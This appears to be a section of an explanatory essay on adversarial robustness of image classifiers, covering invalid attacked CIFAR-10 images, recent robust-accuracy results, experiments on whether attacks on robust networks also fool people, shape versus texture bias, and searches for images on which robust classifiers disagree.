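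The three people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly. Assuming they would also have been right on the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. In one example, the attack had changed an image of a horse so that people took it for a different animal.

The group called an attacked image valid if two of the four judges named the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. Under this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. Most of these no longer showed anything clearly. The other 39%, about 280 images, clearly showed an object of the wrong class, and the network and most of the judges gave the same wrong answer.

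Invalid images make the last points of the benchmark meaningless, because above some level a higher score means less agreement with people. Suppose an attack changes 100 pictures, and ten of the horses now look like dogs to everybody. A classifier that labels every picture as people do scores 90%, because the benchmark still counts those ten as horses. A classifier that gives every picture its original label scores 100%, although it is wrong about what those ten now show.

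The group found the same problem in training, where the ten-step attack can turn an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, but the image is still labelled "horse". Adversarial training assumes that a small change never alters the right answer, which is sometimes false at 8/255 on images of 32 by 32 pixels.

A fixed list of bad images can't solve this permanently, because the attack produces different ones for each network. Faint noise is enough to fool a fragile network, and a picture of a horse still looks like one afterwards. The attack has to redraw the picture only when the network has become hard to fool in other ways, so invalid images are partly a sign that the network has become more robust.

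But people could still see the right class in 1,902 (72%) of the 2,629 images that the most robust CIFAR-10 network of 2024 got wrong, so they shared only a minority of its errors. After the group removed the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rose to 96.46%.

The human figure is rough. All three people belonged to the research team, and some of their mistakes had nothing to do with the attack, since they also misjudged some of the tiny original pictures. The 90.46% also doesn't measure how well people would do if someone attacked them directly, because these images were designed to fool a network. GPT-4, which the attack did not target either, got 44% of them right.

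### Results since the forecast

The table shows the progress of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

| Images and ℓ∞ budget | Model | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry's network, 2017 | 44.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best in 2021 | 66.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best before Bartoldson's group | 71.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson's group, 2024 | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large vision transformer, 2025 | 75.0 |
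| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best before AdvXL | 59.6 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | AdvXL, 2024 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Larger synthetic data sets, 2025 | 71.5 |

The 2024 network from Bartoldson's group still ranks first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench. MeanSparse, a method that adds a step to the same network to remove small variations in its internal features, seemed to beat it by scoring 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack that used an approximate gradient for the added step lowered this score to 73.10%, but some publications still report 75.28%.

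*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the highest result that no later test is known to have lowered. They trained a vision transformer, mostly on generated images. Their baseline scored 71.31%. Using a larger model raised this to 72.17%, and training the baseline model three times as long instead raised it to 72.52%. They reached 74.97% by training the larger model five times as long as the baseline.

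That fits the forecast reasonably well. According to the 2024 formula, ten times as much computation adds a little over two points at present-day scales, and the next factor of ten adds less than two. The formula describes convolutional networks, so a transformer might follow a different curve, but so far transformers have also made only small gains from large increases in computation. No model has come close enough to 90% to test the ceiling.

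Even these gains may be smaller than they appear. The leading CIFAR-10 models train on huge numbers of generated images, and Pan, Tang and colleagues suggest in *Rethinking RobustBench* that these images may inflate the scores because they are so similar to the test images.

Robust accuracy rose faster on ImageNet. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a billion-parameter network on more than a billion web images, using a procedure they call AdvXL. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training on shrunken images with a single attack step, then finished with a short stage on full-size images with three steps. The network reached 71.0% robust accuracy, 11.4 points above the previous best.

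AdvXL's other result may be more important, because scale improved resistance to a kind of attack that the training didn't include. The network trained only against ℓ∞ changes, but its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks was also about 14 points higher than that of the best earlier model trained the same way. This is closer to what Christiano hoped for than anything in the CIFAR-10 results.

This rate of improvement may not continue. A year later, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reached 71.54% on ImageNet, only half a point higher. The ImageNet budget is also half the CIFAR-10 one, so the similar percentages don't mean the two problems are equally close to being solved.

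Robust models are also still less accurate than ordinary models on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* calculates that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard average 93.65% accuracy on these images, about 6 percentage points below the best ordinary model. On ImageNet the gap is 13 points.

Scale seems to improve robustness somewhat, even without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared a wide range of published vision models and found that robustness to black-box attacks grows with the logarithm of both data and model size. The models still fell short of human vision.

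### What happens when people see the attacks

Other researchers have deliberately tried to make images that fool people, as the AutoAttack images did by accident. The size of the effect depends mostly on which network they attack to make the images.

In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues made adversarial images by attacking ordinary convolutional networks and showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. People made more mistakes than on normal images, but the effect mostly vanished when they had time to look. In 2023 Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and gave people the easier task of choosing which of two altered versions of a picture looked more like a cat, for instance. People picked the version that an attack had pushed towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when the changes were tiny. These effects are weak, and people would still not mistake a vase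 in such a picture for a cat.

Attacks on robust networks have a much larger effect. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) adversarially trained versions of one image classifier at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10, and kept an ordinary version for comparison. They then attacked each version with budgets up to and above 30. On this scale, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and the greatest possible distance is 388. A change of 30, spread evenly, moves every colour value by about 20 steps out of 255, which people can see if they look for it.

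More than a hundred people saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second and picked one of nine animal categories. Pictures made with the ordinary network hardly affected their answers. When pictures were altered at a budget of 30 using the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of answers did not name the original animal. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing.

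Random changes of the same size had no effect, so the result depends on the direction of the change, as it did for networks in 2013. Blending in part of a photograph of the target animal, while keeping the change within the same size limit, didn't work either. Showing the pictures for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference, so the effect differs from the brief confusion that Elsayed's group had found.

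The network adversarially trained at a budget of 1 was a poorer guide to human perception than the one trained at 3. Training at 10 brought no further improvement and made the attacks less efficient. Attacks made with the best network began to steer people towards a chosen category at a budget of about 9. People were still more robust than a second network trained the same way, typically needing about twice as large a change to make as many errors.

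One reading is that people have adversarial examples too. Gaziv and colleagues lean towards it and call the changes "wormholes", short paths between categories that seem far apart. The other reading is that the attack is an efficient way to draw a cat over a dog. If most people now see a cat, it is hard to say in what sense "dog" is still correct. On that view, these pictures are the same as Bartoldson's invalid images, and a classifier that labels them cats hasn't made a mistake.

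Both readings imply that the robust network has learned some of the features people use. Otherwise there would be no reason for a change chosen only to affect the network to look like a cat. This evidence encouraged Davis in 2024, and it is good evidence against the idea that everything gradient descent learns is alien to people. But it shows only that changes that strongly affect the network often affect people, too. It doesn't show that the network responds to everything people respond to, or that it ignores everything they ignore. The researchers similarly note that their method can miss weaknesses in human vision and may sometimes predict ones that don't exist.

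### From texture to shape

Another comparison between networks and people uses pictures that no one has optimised against a classifier. When people see a photograph of a cat with the skin of an elephant, they say "cat", because they go by shape. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues found that standard networks trained on ImageNet usually classified such a picture as "elephant". Texture is often a reliable clue to the class, so it seems closely related to the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described a year later.

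The preference has weakened as models have grown. In 2023 a 22-billion-parameter vision transformer from Google classified images by shape in 87% of such cases, compared with about 96% for people and between 20 and 30% for most earlier models. In the comments on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Wei Dai cited the networks' reliance on fine detail as evidence that machine learning doesn't learn what we want by default, and another reader objected that this was no longer true at scale. A third asked whether scale itself had caused the change or developers had deliberately corrected the bias in their larger models. Comparing published models can't separate these explanations, because the larger models also differ in their data and training.

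Image generators used as classifiers show the same shift. They pick the caption that best explains a picture instead of learning a boundary between classes. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos reported in 2024 that these classifiers rely on shape about as much as people do, and that their errors on unusual images resemble human errors.

A network could classify every image like the elephant-skinned cat by shape and still be fooled by adversarial examples. Such images test whether the network follows shape or texture when the two conflict at full strength. An attacker can instead make a small change to many features at once, including the ones that represent shape.

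### Recognisable attacks on a weak defence

Attacks on robust networks can produce recognisable pictures, but such pictures are not a reliable sign of robustness, as a defence built by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan in 2024 shows. Their classifier takes several copies of an image at different resolutions, with some random noise and shifts, and combines predictions from many of its layers. This design is meant to ensure that a change has to look right at every scale to fool the whole system. Human eyes similarly take in a scene at varying sharpness and from slightly different positions.

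The defence scored well under AutoAttack with little or no adversarial training, and attacks on it produced patterns that looked like the target class. The researchers also got recognisable pictures out of existing models, without changing the models, by altering an image at many resolutions at once. An ordinary attack can use fine static, while a multi-resolution search tends to produce smoother, larger patterns.

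Later in 2024, Jie Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, showed that the defence was hiding its gradient. Standard attacks had failed because of its noise and the way it combined its predictions. Their adaptive attacks used methods already standard in 2018 to average over the randomness and bypass the combining step, and removed most of the robust accuracy.

So a network's gradients can look meaningful to people even when many small changes to its input still fool it. One search happened to find a recognisable picture, but a different search of the same network, within the same budget, found something else. The evidence from Gaziv's group is stronger because adversarial training has withstood years of such attacks, but the same caution applies to any picture offered as proof that a model sees as people do.

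### Searching outside the budget

A network trained against changes of up to 3 on Gaziv's scale gets direct guidance only within 3 of its training photographs. Two photographs are typically 130 apart, so the point halfway between them is about 65 from either, more than twenty times the training limit. The training objective doesn't specify where the boundary between classes should lie at that distance. The network still classifies images there, but its classifications may or may not match ours.

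Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, and looked for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed, such as one that the first labelled a lion and the second a race car. They searched the inputs of an image generator instead of changing a photograph, so that the results would contain object-like forms and not static.

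The search used no gradients. In each round it tried 22 pictures and shifted towards those that came closest to the goal, for at most 500 rounds, or 11,000 pictures, per run. This is a small search by the standards of the field, but it succeeded for every pair of classifiers and every pair of classes tried. The group kept 1,008 pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels.

People mostly agreed with each other. The majority answer among the other viewers predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. The classifiers agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is no better than chance. Their agreement was also no better than chance on pictures where all ten viewers gave the same answer.

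The 50% figure is less bad than it sounds. The two classifiers being compared always gave opposite answers and people had to side with one of them, so the average over all four classifiers had to be 50%. The individual classifiers could still have differed, but all four scored around 50%. If one of them had seen as people do, it would have agreed with them about 86% of the time, and the others would have done worse than chance.

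Seventeen other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures provide a fairer measure. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% agreement between people, so they share a good deal with people even on these pictures. The classifiers agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so many of their errors must be specific to one network.

Across the 17 classifiers, Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between agreement with people and either robust accuracy or model size. All 17 were near the top of the leaderboard, and a wider range of models might show a link. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a gain on the benchmark as a gain in human-like judgement.

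This is compatible with the 2023 experiment. Gaziv's group started from photographs and tested whether changes that sway the network also sway people, while Reznik's group searched for inputs on which networks disagree. An optimiser that maximises one network's score uses whichever features raise it most, whether they are shared or private to that network. Adversarial training has removed many of the private features within a small perturbation budget, so attacks there rely on changes that people can see, but the private features are still available to attacks that exceed the budget.

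Whether people can recognise the images also depends on the kind of search. When Gaziv's group started from random noise instead of a photograph, people still named the intended animal 70% of the time, although the pictures of some animals were often unconvincing. An earlier study by Golan and colleagues searched directly over pixels for images that two classifiers of digits or small photographs would label differently. Both classifiers were robust, but people often couldn't recognise anything in the images, which were much like the fooling images of 2014.

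In experiments on digits and CIFAR-10, Golan's group also found that classifiers that model what each class looks like predicted human judgements on such images better than classifiers that only learn to separate the classes. Nguyen's group had suspected this in 2014. Reznik and colleagues suggest running the same test on newer classifiers built from image generators, but whether the boundaries between their classes are closer to human ones at the scale of ImageNet has not been tested.
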